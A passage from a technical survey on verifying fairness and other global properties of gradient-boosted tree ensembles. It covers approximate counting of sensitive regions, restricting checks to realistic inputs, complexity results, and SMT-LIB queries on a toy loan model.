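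XCount avoids this sum by splitting the problem by the values of the protected features. Each subproblem fixes one pair of values, such as group 0 and group 1. XCount prunes every tree twice, once for each value, and subtracts the two versions before adding anything up. A tree that doesn't test the protected feature cancels out.

In the loan model, tree 1 cancels out. Tree 2 leaves a difference of 1 − (−1) = 2 for incomes below 40 and 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3 for incomes of 40 or more. The diagram for the ensemble therefore has a single test and two numbers. With a gap of 2.5, only the high-income branch remains, and it represents two sensitive regions, one in each group.

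### Merging overlapping counts

A protected feature with several thresholds leads to overlapping subproblems. If the feature is age, for example, people in a middle band are compared with both younger and older people, and the same region can be sensitive in both comparisons. Adding the counts would then count that region twice.

XCount estimates the size of the union with a sampling method from Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty (2026), in *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model*. Soos, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *Engineering an Efficient Approximate DNF-Counter*, had already used the method to count the solutions of logical formulas. It goes through the sets one at a time and keeps a random sample of their elements, starting with a sampling probability p of 1:

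1. When a new set arrives, remove all its elements from the sample.
2. Add each element of the new set to the sample with probability p.
3. If the sample would exceed a fixed limit, discard each element with probability ½ and halve p.
4. After the last set, divide the size of the sample by p.

Step 1 gives every element the same chance of being in the sample, because only the last set that contains an element determines whether it stays. Without this step, an element that belongs to five sets would have five chances to enter the sample.

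The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. If C is the true count and Ĉ the estimate, the guarantee is

P( (1 − ε)C ≤ Ĉ ≤ (1 + ε)C ) ≥ 1 − δ

With both parameters set to 0.1, XCount's sample never needs more than about 6,600 regions, even if the true count is in the billions. Meel and colleagues have formalized the proofs for their version in the proof-checking language Lean.

XCount's change to step 2 weakens the guarantee for small counts. The published algorithm draws a random number of regions from each set, with repetition, even while p is 1. By the paper's analysis, the estimate for a model with two sensitive regions would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and would equal 2 only 27 per cent of the time. The original method keeps every element as long as p is 1, so it counts small unions exactly. For counts in the thousands, the difference hardly matters.

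The same method can estimate the volume of a union of boxes, a task known as Klee's measure problem. It requires only computing the size of each set, drawing random elements from it and checking whether a given element belongs to it, all of which are easy for boxes on a fine grid. The time per box grows only linearly with the number of features, so a tool like BoxQTE could use this method when computing the exact volume of the union takes too long.

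### How many questions XCount can answer

Naik and colleagues compared XCount with three alternatives on 3,194 questions. Each question concerned one feature of an XGBoost model with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, trained on one of ten data sets. The gap was 2 for most data sets, and d was 1. Each run was limited to 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. Ganak and ApproxMC are general-purpose programs that count the solutions of logical formulas, Ganak exactly and ApproxMC approximately.

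| Method | Questions answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | 1,552 | 49% |
| Ganak | 721 | 23% |
| ApproxMC | 579 | 18% |
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | 153 | 5% |

XCount's estimates were within 10 per cent of the exact count for 99 per cent of the queries that Ganak also finished. But XCount failed on about half of all queries, and on more than half of those about models with over 400 thresholds. SViM, which only has to find one violating pair, solved every query in its own tests. Counting solutions is also harder in theory than finding one.

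In a separate test on the Adult data, XCount's tree-by-tree subtraction contributed more than its sampling. The full method answered 345 of 509 questions, compared with 289 when it merged the subproblems exactly instead of by sampling, and 197 when it added up the trees before subtracting.

### Volume, regions and people

None of these figures is the share of real applicants whom a model treats fairly. Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn less than 40. The following changes to the loan model or its setting affect the three measures differently, again with a gap of 2.5:

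| Situation | Fair share of volume | Sensitive regions | Applicants treated fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Income range extended to 200 | 20% | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| New tree adds 0.1 from an income of 70 upwards | 40% | 4 of 6 | 50% |
| Nine in ten applicants now earn less than 40 | 40% | 2 of 4 | 90% |

The volume depends on the limits chosen for the domain. Suppose a model also used savings, with a range from 0 to 1,000,000, and nearly all applicants had less than 20,000. Inputs with savings above 20,000 would make up 98 per cent of the volume, so the fair share would mainly describe decisions the lender almost never makes. A model with a fair share of 99.96 per cent could therefore still treat many actual applicants unfairly, if they are concentrated in the remaining 0.04 per cent.

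The region count depends on where the trees place their thresholds, not on the outer limits. Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator that allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1 per cent of the input space, and suggest using the count to check this. But each region counts once, whether it covers an income range of 1 or 60, so 1 per cent of the regions may cover more or less than 1 per cent of the input space. The lender could also lower the percentage without changing any decisions. Adding 39 splits below an income of 40, with negligible leaf values, would bring the total to 82 regions, of which only two would be sensitive, and reduce the sensitive share from 50 to 2.4 per cent.

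Comparing models therefore requires a common grid. Naik and colleagues trained models on the Adult data with four levels of L1 regularization, a penalty on large leaf values. For each comparison, they used the thresholds of all four models. Stronger regularization reduced the number of sensitive regions, while accuracy stayed at about 86 per cent. They conclude that the count can help detect overfitting. However, the penalty also shrinks the scores, and they kept the gap fixed at 0.5. Halving every leaf value in the loan model would leave all its decisions unchanged, but the largest difference between the groups would fall from 3 to 1.5. With a gap of 2.5, the model would then have no sensitive regions.

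To find the share of actual applicants, a verifier has to weight each box by its probability, as it does for demographic parity. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) proposes a general way to do this. The user supplies a property and a probability distribution over the inputs, and the verifier adds up the probability of all the regions where the property holds. The distribution can be a model learned from data, such as a tree whose leaves store the probability of each box, and the default is uniform if the user has nothing better. The framework covers random forests and neural networks, but Morettin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet scale to large models.

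Weighting by population has its own drawback because it can hide unfairness to minorities. Calzavara and colleagues point out that fairness matters particularly for these groups, who may be poorly represented in the data. If a model treats only one small community unfairly, the share of people treated fairly will still be close to 100 per cent. The share treated unfairly may also be measured wrongly if the distribution was learned from too few members of that community. Galhotra and colleagues therefore use separate scores for a bank's own customers and for all possible applicants.

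## Restricting the check to realistic inputs

A global search covers every combination of feature values, including ones that will never occur in practice. On the Adult data, Varshney and colleagues used their tool SViM to look for two people who differ only in sex and get different predictions. It returned an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay, and who left education after secondary school but has an education code three levels above a bachelor's degree. For a question about age, it returned someone who has never worked but spends 92 hours a week in a transport job.

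Both answers are correct, because the model does change its prediction. The objection is that they show little about how the model treats actual people. A property proved for all inputs also holds for the realistic ones, so a lender needs to restrict the domain only if the unrestricted check finds a counterexample.

### Bounds on each feature

The simplest restriction gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. These limits fit into every encoding and usually save time. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs even slightly outside them. Kumar rounded the observed ranges to convenient numbers, which excluded one real site because its shaking was 0.329 g and the lower limit was 0.33 g.

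Bounds on individual features cannot rule out strange combinations of values, whether the values are ordinary or extreme. When Varshney and colleagues tested a diabetes model for sensitivity to blood pressure, SViM returned a pair of inputs describing an 81-year-old with 17 pregnancies, a body mass index of 67.1 and an insulin level of 846. Each of these values appears to be the highest in its column of the data, so the pair lies in a corner of the region the bounds allow.

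### Rules that link features

Devos and colleagues add background knowledge to the formula as constraints. Some constraints come from the subject, such as the rule that footballers cannot take a penalty with their hands. The rest come from data preparation. For example, exactly one of a variable's categories must be true, and if a text feature records that a two-word phrase is present, both words must be present too.

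Suppose the loan model also stored housing as three yes/no features. In terms of 0/1 variables, the rule is

owner + tenant + with family = 1

An implication such as "husband implies married" becomes the constraint husband ≤ married. Without such rules, a solver can report scores that are too high. For example, if one new tree added a point for owners and another added a point for tenants, the solver could count both points for the same applicant and report a maximum of 4.5 instead of 3.5.

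Listing every rule in advance is hard. Devos and colleagues ran into this problem with a football model trained on 1.1 million actions, and suggest using the solver's answers to find missing rules. They asked whether two actions in midfield, including a backward pass, could lead to a scoring chance above 10 per cent. The solver proved that two passes never could, but found sequences of a pass and a dribble that did. An analyst can inspect these sequences, add a rule to exclude any that are impossible, and run the query again.

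Software can also learn rules from data. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, search for short if-then rules that hold in every known row, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They found an average of about 2,100 rules per data set, and the rules were on average about 99 per cent accurate on new rows.

That accuracy is less reassuring when a verifier enforces all the rules at once, because breaking any one of them excludes a real person from the proof. If each of 2,000 rules fails for 1 per cent of new rows, the average new row breaks 20 rules. The failures may be concentrated in a few unusual rows, but the verifier could still wrongly exclude far more than 1 per cent of people.

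Yu and colleagues recommend discarding rules that do badly on test data. They also identify which rules a result depends on by removing one at a time and checking whether the result still holds. A lender could do the same with a fairness proof, and would then have to review only the rules the proof depends on.

In a two-input check, the rules must apply to both inputs. This can hide unfairness, as in Cooper and Bousdira's example of parental leave. If all husbands must be male, no husband can appear in a counterexample. One solution is to let the relationship change along with sex. If the rules require married men to be husbands and married women to be wives, the verifier compares each husband with a wife who has the same job, age and education.

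### Ranking counterexamples by plausibility

Varshney and colleagues use the distribution of the data in two ways, one of which changes only what the solver looks for first. For each feature, SViM computes the share of training rows in each interval between the ensemble's thresholds. Let π_f(v) be the share for the interval that contains the value v. The plausibility of an input with d features, and of a pair, is then

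π(x) = π₁(x₁) · π₂(x₂) · … · π_d(x_d)

u(x, x′) = π(x) · π(x′)

SViM searches for the pair with the highest u among those that have the required gap between their predictions. A MILP objective has to be a sum, so SViM maximizes the logarithm of u. Suppose a feature has thresholds θ₁ to θ_K, and p₀ to p_K are the shares of its intervals from left to right. With bₖ = 1 if the value is below θₖ, the logarithm of the feature's share is

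log p_K + sum over k of (log pₖ₋₁ − log pₖ) · bₖ

The bits for all thresholds above the value are 1, and the terms cancel, leaving only the logarithm for the value's own interval. An interval with no training rows needs a small positive share because zero has no logarithm.

For example, suppose a third tree in the loan model adds 0.1 to the score for incomes of 70 or more. Suppose also that half of the training rows have incomes below 40, 40 per cent have incomes from 40 up to 70, and 10 per cent have incomes of 70 or more. At an income of 50, only the bit for 70 is 1, so the formula gives log 0.1 + (log 0.4 − log 0.1) = log 0.4. The group changes the decision in both upper intervals. Each pair has one person from each group, so only income affects the ranking. Income contributes 0.4² = 0.16 for a pair in the middle interval and 0.1² = 0.01 for a pair in the top one, so SViM reports two applicants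 who earn between 40 and 70.

This objective ranks violations by plausibility without excluding any, so if no pair has the required gap, the proof covers the whole domain. If the search finishes and reports a violation, no other violation is more plausible by this measure. Varshney and colleagues mention that one could also require a minimum value of u, which would exclude pairs below it.

The measure is weak because it treats features as independent. For example, if 40 per cent of rows were husbands and 33 per cent were women, it would put the share of female husbands at 13 per cent.

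### Excluding empty regions

The other method removes parts of the domain that contain no training data. Varshney and colleagues call these parts cavities. A cavity is a box that limits a few features to ranges between the ensemble's thresholds. The SMT solver Z3 finds the features and their ranges, with an objective that favours wide ranges. Every training row must fall outside at least one of these ranges.

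The negation of a box is a clause, a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. If nobody in the data were in group 1 with an income of 70 or more, the clause would be "income < 70 or group 0". SViM adds up to 1,500 such clauses to the MILP, each with at most three conditions. It looks first for gaps in single features, then for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data.

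Unlike the objective, these clauses change the property being checked. Suppose people in group 1 with high incomes have stopped applying because they expect a refusal, and the lender computes the cavities from recent applications. The clause "income < 40 or group 0" then removes every counterexample in the original loan model. The solver would prove that the group never affects a decision, but only because the check excludes the people whom the model treats unfairly.

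### Models with several classes

A boosted model with several classes has a separate set of trees, and so a separate score, for each class. SViM asks whether changing the chosen features can move the prediction from class a to class b. It requires the probability of a at x to be at least r times that of any other class, and likewise for b at x′. Softmax divides all the exponentials by the same total, so these conditions become linear:

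f_a(x) ≥ f_c(x) + ln r for every class c ≠ a

f_b(x′) ≥ f_c(x′) + ln r for every class c ≠ b

With r = 3, for example, the winning score must lead by about 1.1. Each run checks one pair of classes that the user names in advance, so checking every pair in a ten-class model takes 45 runs.

Varshney and colleagues tested 538 questions on eight models with 100 trees each. SViM was about 15 times as fast as the basic two-copy MILP encoding. The basic encoding timed out on 256 questions, while SViM answered them all. For the clothing and digit images, which have 784 pixels, they tested only the 100 pixels that the trees use most.

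### How realistic the pairs become

To measure realism, Varshney and colleagues computed the distance from the nearest training row to the box containing the counterexample. They ignored the features that were allowed to change. The results cover two-class models only:

| Search | Average distance | Closer to the data than an ordinary search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.57 | |
| Without empty regions | 0.31 | 81% |
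| Most plausible pair | 0.26 | 77% |
| Both methods | 0.17 | 87% |

For sex in the Adult data, the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.11. The new pair consists of two 46-year-old self-employed craftspeople who work 50 hours a week. Both are recorded as husbands, although one is a woman, and both are listed with a doctorate but the education code for a bachelor's degree. The distance ignores sex, so recording the woman as a husband does not increase it.

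In the diabetes example, the distance fell from 0.35 to 0.03. The new pair is far more believable: a 21-year-old with no pregnancies, whose blood pressure is 70 in one input and 79 in the other. Her insulin level and skin thickness are both zero, as they are in the nearest training row. These zeros almost certainly stand for missing measurements, so a search that stays close to the data can also reproduce its errors.

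The largest models had 800 trees with a maximum depth of 5 or 6, and were trained on the German credit data. The paper's abstract gives their depth as 8, but the models of that depth had only 60 trees. Run times fell when two to five features could change instead of one. Varshney and colleagues explain that fewer features then have to stay the same in both inputs, which leaves less to search. Letting more features change probably also makes violations easier to find.

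### Faster or slower

Extra constraints can save time if they let a verifier prune more branches before the solver starts. Yu and colleagues found that learned rules made it much faster to explain the predictions of boosted trees. These explanations, like Cooper and Bousdira's, must guarantee the prediction, so each one requires a proof that no counterexample exists. On the Adult data, the rules also shortened the smallest explanations from 5.0 to 2.8 features on average, because the guarantee had to cover fewer combinations of feature values.

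More elaborate models of the data can slow the solver down. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest change to a person's features that alters the prediction. They require that an isolation forest not flag the changed features as an outlier. An isolation forest is a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual rows are separated from the rest after only a few splits, so a short average path marks an outlier. The solver can encode these trees the same way as the model's trees, with path lengths in place of leaf values. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, had already done this with mixed-integer programming.

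Without the isolation forest, between 18 and 96 per cent of the answers were plausible by the forest's standard, depending on the data set. Adding it made all the answers plausible but raised the median time by a factor of 1.7 to 11. Some slowdown is expected, since the solver had to handle 200 trees instead of 100. A two-input check would need the isolation forest twice, once for each input.

The setting also labelled 10 per cent of the training rows as outliers. In a data set the size of Adult, with 45,222 rows, that would be about 4,500 real people whom a proof restricted in this way would not cover.

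### The case for checking where data are sparse

A good argument against leaving out regions without data is that a proof adds most there, since ordinary testing already shows how a model behaves where data are plentiful. Every leaf normally contains training rows, but many output configurations may contain none, as in the eight-tree housing model. The model still assigns each of these configurations a score, which nobody has compared with a real outcome.

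Errors in regions with little or no data can have serious consequences. For example, only four recorded sites meet the conditions of Kumar's distance rule, and the unconstrained model breaks the rule there. Spammers can choose unusual inputs, and a lender entering a new market will meet applicants unlike those in the old data. Devos and colleagues consider questions about unobserved cases particularly important because the answers show how a model extrapolates.

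The argument does not apply to inputs that cannot exist. If the form allows only one answer, nobody can be recorded as both an owner and a tenant, so excluding this combination loses nothing. An 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week is unlikely but possible. Hard constraints therefore seem best for impossible inputs only, and the objective for unlikely ones, because it prioritizes realistic violations without weakening a proof.

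If a property holds only under stronger restrictions, the lender can check whether each new applicant meets them. This check is quick for bounds, rules and clauses. The proof does not cover applicants who fail the check, so the lender can pass their applications to a human reviewer.

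## Which global properties stay tractable

The searches in the preceding sections can all take exponential time in the worst case, but some questions about an ensemble are much easier. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size. Here the input is the ensemble, written out node by node, and the query.

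### One tree, few features or few trees

For a single tree, all the base properties are easy to check. A range query needs one pass over the leaves. For a two-input query, the verifier checks every pair of leaves to see whether their boxes overlap on every feature that must stay the same. If tree 2 of the loan model were the whole model, its leaves worth 0.5 and −2.5 would overlap on income and have different labels, so the group would affect the decision. For global robustness, the verifier checks whether the boxes lie within ε of each other instead of whether they overlap. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) proves that nine kinds of query are tractable for single trees with yes/no features. They include whether a feature is irrelevant to the label, whether the label is monotone in it, and how many inputs get each label.

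An ensemble of any size is also tractable if the number of features is fixed. With t thresholds spread over k features, the grid of cells has at most

(t/k + 1)^k

cells, and running the model on one point per cell gives every possible score. Kumar's earthquake model has four features and 2,280 tests, so its grid has at most 571^4 cells, or about 10^11. At the speed of Kumar's uniform grid test, checking every cell would take at most three and a half hours and, unlike that test, miss nothing. But the number of cells explodes as features are added: with 28 features and ten thresholds each, there are about 10^29.

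The third easy case is a fixed number of trees. M trees with at most L leaves each have at most L^M output configurations, so a two-input query requires comparing at most L^(2M) pairs. If M is fixed, both numbers are polynomial in the size of the trees.

This count contradicts a remark by Ahmad and colleagues, who write that sensitivity remains NP-hard if the number of trees is fixed and only their depth varies. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have at most 10^12 pairs of configurations, however deep they are. A tree of depth d can have 2^d leaves, so the remark would make sense if running time were compared with depth alone, but then a single tree would also be hard, and the same paper calls that case polynomial. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, also find tractability when the number of trees is fixed. One problem they study is deciding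 whether a given set of feature values guarantees the label. When the set is empty, this means deciding whether the model gives every input the same label, and their algorithm takes time of the order of L^M.

The exponent probably can't be removed. Suppose a company wants to pick one person from each of k departments so that every two of them get along. Feature i is the person picked from department i. For each of the P pairs of departments, one tree returns 1/P if the two people picked get along and −1 if they don't. The ensemble's score is then 1 if everyone gets along and at most −1/P otherwise, so finding an input with a non-negative score means finding such a team. This is the clique problem, and the exponent in the best known algorithms for it grows with k. The construction uses k features and k(k − 1)/2 trees, so it applies to both limits.

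Such problems are W[1]-hard, which means that an algorithm whose running time has a fixed exponent is very unlikely to exist. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves this hardness for forests that decide by majority vote, with the number of trees as the parameter. The hardness disappears if the size of each tree is also limited.

Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. Using fewer trees does lower the upper bound on the number of leaf combinations, but the bound remains large unless there are very few trees. With 3,200 leaves in total, 100 trees allow up to 10^150 combinations, ten trees up to 10^25, and four trees up to 4 × 10^11.

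### Turning a logic puzzle into an ensemble

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one translates a known NP-hard problem into it. For tree ensembles, the known problem is usually 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

A tree of depth 3 can represent one clause. It tests the three variables in turn and stops as soon as one of them satisfies the clause. For m clauses, the ensemble has m trees, and each returns 1/m if its clause is satisfied and −1 if not. If all clauses are satisfied, the score is 1. If at least one fails, the score is at most

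−1 + (m − 1)/m = −1/m

An applicant therefore gets the positive label exactly when their feature values solve the puzzle. Deciding whether any input can reach a positive score is as hard as 3-SAT. Ahmad and colleagues credit this result to Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph.

Ahmad and colleagues extend the construction to sensitivity by adding a feature z and a clause containing only z. If z is false, this clause fails and the model refuses everyone. If z is true, the decision depends only on the original puzzle. Changing z can therefore change a decision exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Two inputs are enough to confirm a violation, so the problem is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. It remains NP-complete if any fixed number of features may change, or all of them. Deciding whether two ensembles ever give different labels is also hard, because one of them could be a model that refuses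 everyone.

Audemard and colleagues had already proved a similar result in 2021. Their forest combines k clause trees with k − 1 trees that always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause tree to vote yes. They use it to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feature is irrelevant or whether the label is monotone in it. Their proof starts from clauses of any length, but it also works for 3-SAT, where it needs only trees of depth 3.

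In Ahmad and colleagues' construction, only the label is hard to analyse. With m original clauses, changing z from false to true raises the score by 1 + 1/(m + 1), whatever the other features are. The model is therefore monotone in z, and the largest score gap that z can cause is this same amount. It is hard to determine whether the two scores can lie on opposite sides of zero and so give different labels.

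### What changes with depth

Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity is still hard when every tree has depth at most 2. Clauses with two variables would fit into such trees, but 2-SAT, the version of the puzzle with two variables per clause, is solvable in polynomial time. The table gives the answer and compares four queries. "Hard" means that finding a violation is NP-hard.

| Maximum depth | Score limit | Monotone score, one feature | Largest score gap, one feature | Label change, one feature |
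|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| 2 | hard | easy | easy | hard |
| 3 or more | hard | hard | hard | hard |

The entries for depths 1 and 2, and the depth 3 entries for monotonicity and the score gap, are short derivations given below, not published theorems. The derivations assume that each feature can take any value in its own range, whatever the values of the other features.

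At depth 1, every tree tests a single feature. Adding up all the trees that test the same feature gives one step function per feature:

f(x) = β₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_k(x_k)

We can maximize the score by maximizing each function separately. The score is monotone in feature j if g_j never decreases, and the largest gap in the score that feature j can cause is the difference between the highest and lowest values of g_j.

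Checking whether a feature can change the label is hard even here, because the other features have to bring the score close enough to zero. This is the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. For the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and the target 13, three yes/no features add 4, 7 and 9 points, the base score is −13, and the tested feature subtracts 1 point. The tested feature can change the label only if the score without it is at least 0 but below 1. Scores are whole numbers, so the chosen points must add up to exactly 13, as 4 and 9 do. With a target of 12 and a base score of −12, no choice works, and the label never depends on the tested feature.

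Subset sum is only hard for numbers with many digits. When the numbers are short, a program can go through the features one by one and keep a list of all the totals reached so far. If 100 trees of depth 1 have leaf values between −1 and 1 with three decimal places, there are at most 200,001 different totals. Checking for label changes at depth 1 is therefore rarely hard in practice, especially since a verifier can round the leaf values conservatively, as SensPB does.

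Depth 2 is different because the ensemble can count satisfied clauses. MAX-2-SAT is the problem of deciding whether at least K clauses, each with two variables, can be true together. It is NP-hard, although deciding whether all the clauses can be true together takes only polynomial time. For example, the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" can't all be true, but every assignment of a and b satisfies exactly three of them.

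Each clause becomes a tree of depth 2 that returns 1 if the clause is true and 0 if not. The score is the number of true clauses, so asking whether it can reach K is a range query. To test whether changing a feature z can change the label, we set the base score to −K and add a tree that returns 0 if z is false and −(m + 1) if z is true, where m is the number of clauses. The score is always negative when z is true, and when z is false it reaches zero exactly when at least K clauses are true. Sensitivity at depth 2 is therefore NP-complete. Unlike at depth 1, the problem is hard even when the leaf values are small whole numbers, so rounding them doesn't help.

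Monotonicity and the score gap remain easy at depth 2 because most of the model cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Let the tested feature change from one fixed value to another. There are two kinds of tree to consider:

- If the root tests the changing feature, each of the two scores comes from a subtree that tests at most one other feature. The difference is one function of a single feature minus another.
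- If the root tests some other feature, the changing feature can matter only below it. The difference then depends only on the feature at the root.

The difference between the scores, summed over all trees, is a sum of one-feature functions, so we can maximize or minimize each function separately. In the loan model, which has depth 2, the gap between groups depends only on income and is at most 3. If a third tree gave group 0 an extra 0.3 points for high savings, the largest gap would be 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, and we could find the 3 and the 0.3 separately. The verifier repeats this for each pair of segments of the tested feature, or only for neighbouring segments when it checks monotonicity.

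The same method works for the explainable boosting machines in Kumar's study, which sum functions of one or two features. It can prove their monotonicity in polynomial time, but finding their highest score is NP-hard in general.

At depth 3, each clause tree can test z first. It returns 1 if z and its clause are both true, and 0 otherwise. The gap between the ensemble's scores for z true and z false is then the number of true clauses, so finding the largest gap solves MAX-2-SAT. For monotonicity, we replace the 1 with −1 and add a tree that returns K − ½ when z is true and 0 otherwise. Changing z from false to true then lowers the score exactly when at least K clauses are true.

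Monotonicity of the label, as opposed to the score, belongs in the last column of the table. In the subset-sum example, the tested feature lowers the score by 1, so whenever the label changes, it falls. Global robustness is no easier, because if the tested feature is continuous, all others are yes/no features and ε is below 1, two inputs within ε of each other can differ only in the tested feature.

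### Counting

#P is the class of problems that ask for the number of solutions to an NP problem, and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Naik and colleagues note that programs searching for one solution of a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, while programs counting all the solutions are far more limited.

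Even for tree ensembles of depth 1, some global properties are easy to compute and others can be hard. With yes/no features, such an ensemble is a linear model, which adds a fixed number of points for each true feature. We can read off its highest score immediately. But Bassan and colleagues list counting the inputs with a given label as #P-complete for linear models, unless the weights are small enough for an algorithm that tracks every possible total.

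At depth 2, the gap between two scores can be any sum of points for the other features. Finding the largest gap is easy, but counting the regions where the gap exceeds a limit is #P-hard. In Ahmad and colleagues' 3-SAT construction, each solution gives one input with z true and one with z false, so the number of inputs whose label depends on z is twice the number of solutions.

A verifier can still count the approved inputs easily for a single tree by adding up the volumes of the approving leaves, and for a fixed number of trees by adding up the volumes of the approving output configurations. Counting the inputs that have a violating partner can be harder, even for one tree. Suppose a lender has many offices, and the tree first tests which office received the application. One office refuses everyone, and each of the others approves applicants who meet all the conditions on its own short list.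 The choice of office matters for exactly the applicants who satisfy at least one list. Because the lists overlap, counting these applicants exactly is #P-hard, although a single pair of leaves is enough to show that the office matters.

This difficulty comes from the overlaps, which BoxQTE and XCount also have to handle. A good estimate of the count is much easier, because the sampling method that XCount adapts can efficiently estimate the size of a union of boxes. Approximate counting is therefore tractable for one tree or a fixed number of trees.

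### When every applicant needs a way to approval

The four base formulas say that something holds for all inputs or all pairs of inputs. Some reasonable requirements have a different form. A lender might want every applicant to be able to get the loan by changing features within their control, such as income or savings. If A is the set of these features, the requirement is:

for all x in X, there is an x′ in X: xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i not in A, and f(x′) ≥ 0

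The loan model fails this for A = {income} because nobody in group 1 gets the loan at any income. A counterexample is a single applicant in group 1. To confirm it, we have to run the model on that applicant and also prove that no other income would lead to approval, which is itself a range query.

Problems of this kind are one level above NP, in the class Σ₂ᵖ, where a yes answer has a short certificate but checking it may require solving a coNP problem. Finding an applicant without a way to approval is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class, even when the trees have depth 3. To show this, we build the clause trees for a 3-SAT formula and divide its variables into those an applicant can change and those they can't. Every applicant then has a way to approval exactly when, for every setting of the fixed variables, some setting of the others satisfies the formula.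 Deciding whether this holds is a standard complete problem for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ.

Verification is no longer easy even for a single tree. In the office example, if applicants can change only their office, whether every applicant could be approved at some office depends on whether the lists of conditions together cover all possible applicants. Checking this is coNP-complete.

Bassan and colleagues found the same jump in complexity for a related problem, the search for a smallest set of feature values that guarantees a prediction. It is NP-complete for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for an ensemble. They note that solving such problems can take exponentially many calls to an ordinary solver in the worst case. A verifier for the loan requirement would have to propose an applicant, search for a change that leads to approval, and try another applicant if the search succeeds.

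### Why solvers can still handle large models

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on every ensemble, but one may still be fast on the ensembles people train. Chandra and colleagues prove that finding a glitch is NP-complete for trees of depth 4, yet their tool handles most models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8.

The tractable cases explain little of this success. A model with 100 trees of depth 6 can have 64^100 leaf combinations, so a polynomial bound for a fixed number of trees is of no use. Nor is the guarantee for Ordyniak and colleagues' algorithm, which is meant for forests with a limited number and size of trees. It depends on a measure of the model's complexity that they bound by 3 · 2^N, where N is the number of leaves with the less common label, summed over all trees. With ten such leaves in each of 100 trees, the bound is about 10^301.

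Trained models differ from the constructions in the proofs in several ways that probably matter more. In the 3-SAT construction, the trees test different combinations of variables and rarely conflict. Trees trained on the same data tend to split on the same important features, so no single input can reach most combinations of their leaves, as in the eight-tree housing model.

The clause trees also have equal weight, so a search can't ignore any of them. In a boosted model, by contrast, later trees usually correct smaller errors and have smaller leaf values. Once a search has chosen leaves for the trees with large values, the remaining trees may no longer be able to change the answer.

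The constructions also depend on a threshold K that is difficult to reach, since MAX-2-SAT is hardest when K is close to the largest number of clauses that can be true together. A verifier's question is often far from such a threshold, either because there are many violations or because nothing comes close to one. Ahmad and colleagues report both situations in their appendix. Each of the eight features in their RNA model could change a confident prediction, while none of the ten pixels they tested in a digit model could. SensPB answered each of these questions in less than 16 seconds.

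Near the limit, the theoretical difficulty shows up in practice. Devos and colleagues' solver had timeouts on the census data, and SensPB slowed down at larger gaps.

A lender can also make a query easier by choosing a suitable model. Limiting the trees to depth 2 makes monotonicity tractable to verify, regardless of the number of trees or features. If the model is trained with monotone constraints, checking each tree separately is enough at any depth. Neither choice makes it easy to prove that a protected attribute never changes a decision. In general, that query is guaranteed to be tractable only for models with very few trees or features, or with trees of depth 1 and rounded leaf values.

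## Query languages and general-purpose verifiers

Many of the tools described so far handle only one kind of question. SensPB and SViM search for two inputs that differ in chosen features, BoxQTE computes a fair share, and Chandra and colleagues' tool searches for glitches. A lender with a different question would need a new algorithm or a general-purpose verifier that accepts questions in a query language. These languages differ in what they can express, and the more general tools are sometimes much slower.

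### SMT-LIB: one function, many questions

SMT-LIB is the standard input language for SMT solvers. Devos and colleagues accept any question that can be written in it, and combine three parts into one formula:

ensemble ∧ question ∧ background knowledge

The question can refer to the features and the score, and it can introduce its own variables. It can also involve several copies of the ensemble or several different ensembles.

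For the loan model, we can define the score once, as a function of income and group:

```
(define-fun f ((income Real) (group Int)) Real
  (+ (ite (< income 40.0) (- 2.0) 2.0)
     (ite (< income 40.0)
          (ite (= group 0) 1.0 (- 1.0))
          (ite (= group 0) 0.5 (- 2.5)))))
```

SMT-LIB puts the operator before its arguments, and "ite" stands for if-then-else. We then declare the incomes i and i2 and the groups g and g2, and restrict them to the domain. Each property now needs only a few constraints, which describe a violation:

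| Property | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No score is above 2 | `(> (f i g) 2.0)` | violated: income 50, group 0 |
| The score is monotone in income | `(<= i i2)`, `(> (f i g) (f i2 g))` | no solution, so proved |
| The group never changes the decision | `(>= (f i g) 0.0)`, `(< (f i g2) 0.0)` | violated: income 50, groups 0 and 1 |
| Global robustness with ε = 0.5 | `(<= (- i i2) 0.5)`, `(<= (- i2 i) 0.5)`, `(>= (f i g) 0.0)`, `(< (f i2 g) 0.0)` | violated: incomes 40 and 39.8, group 0 |

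The last query uses the same group for both applicants because the two groups are a distance of 1 apart.

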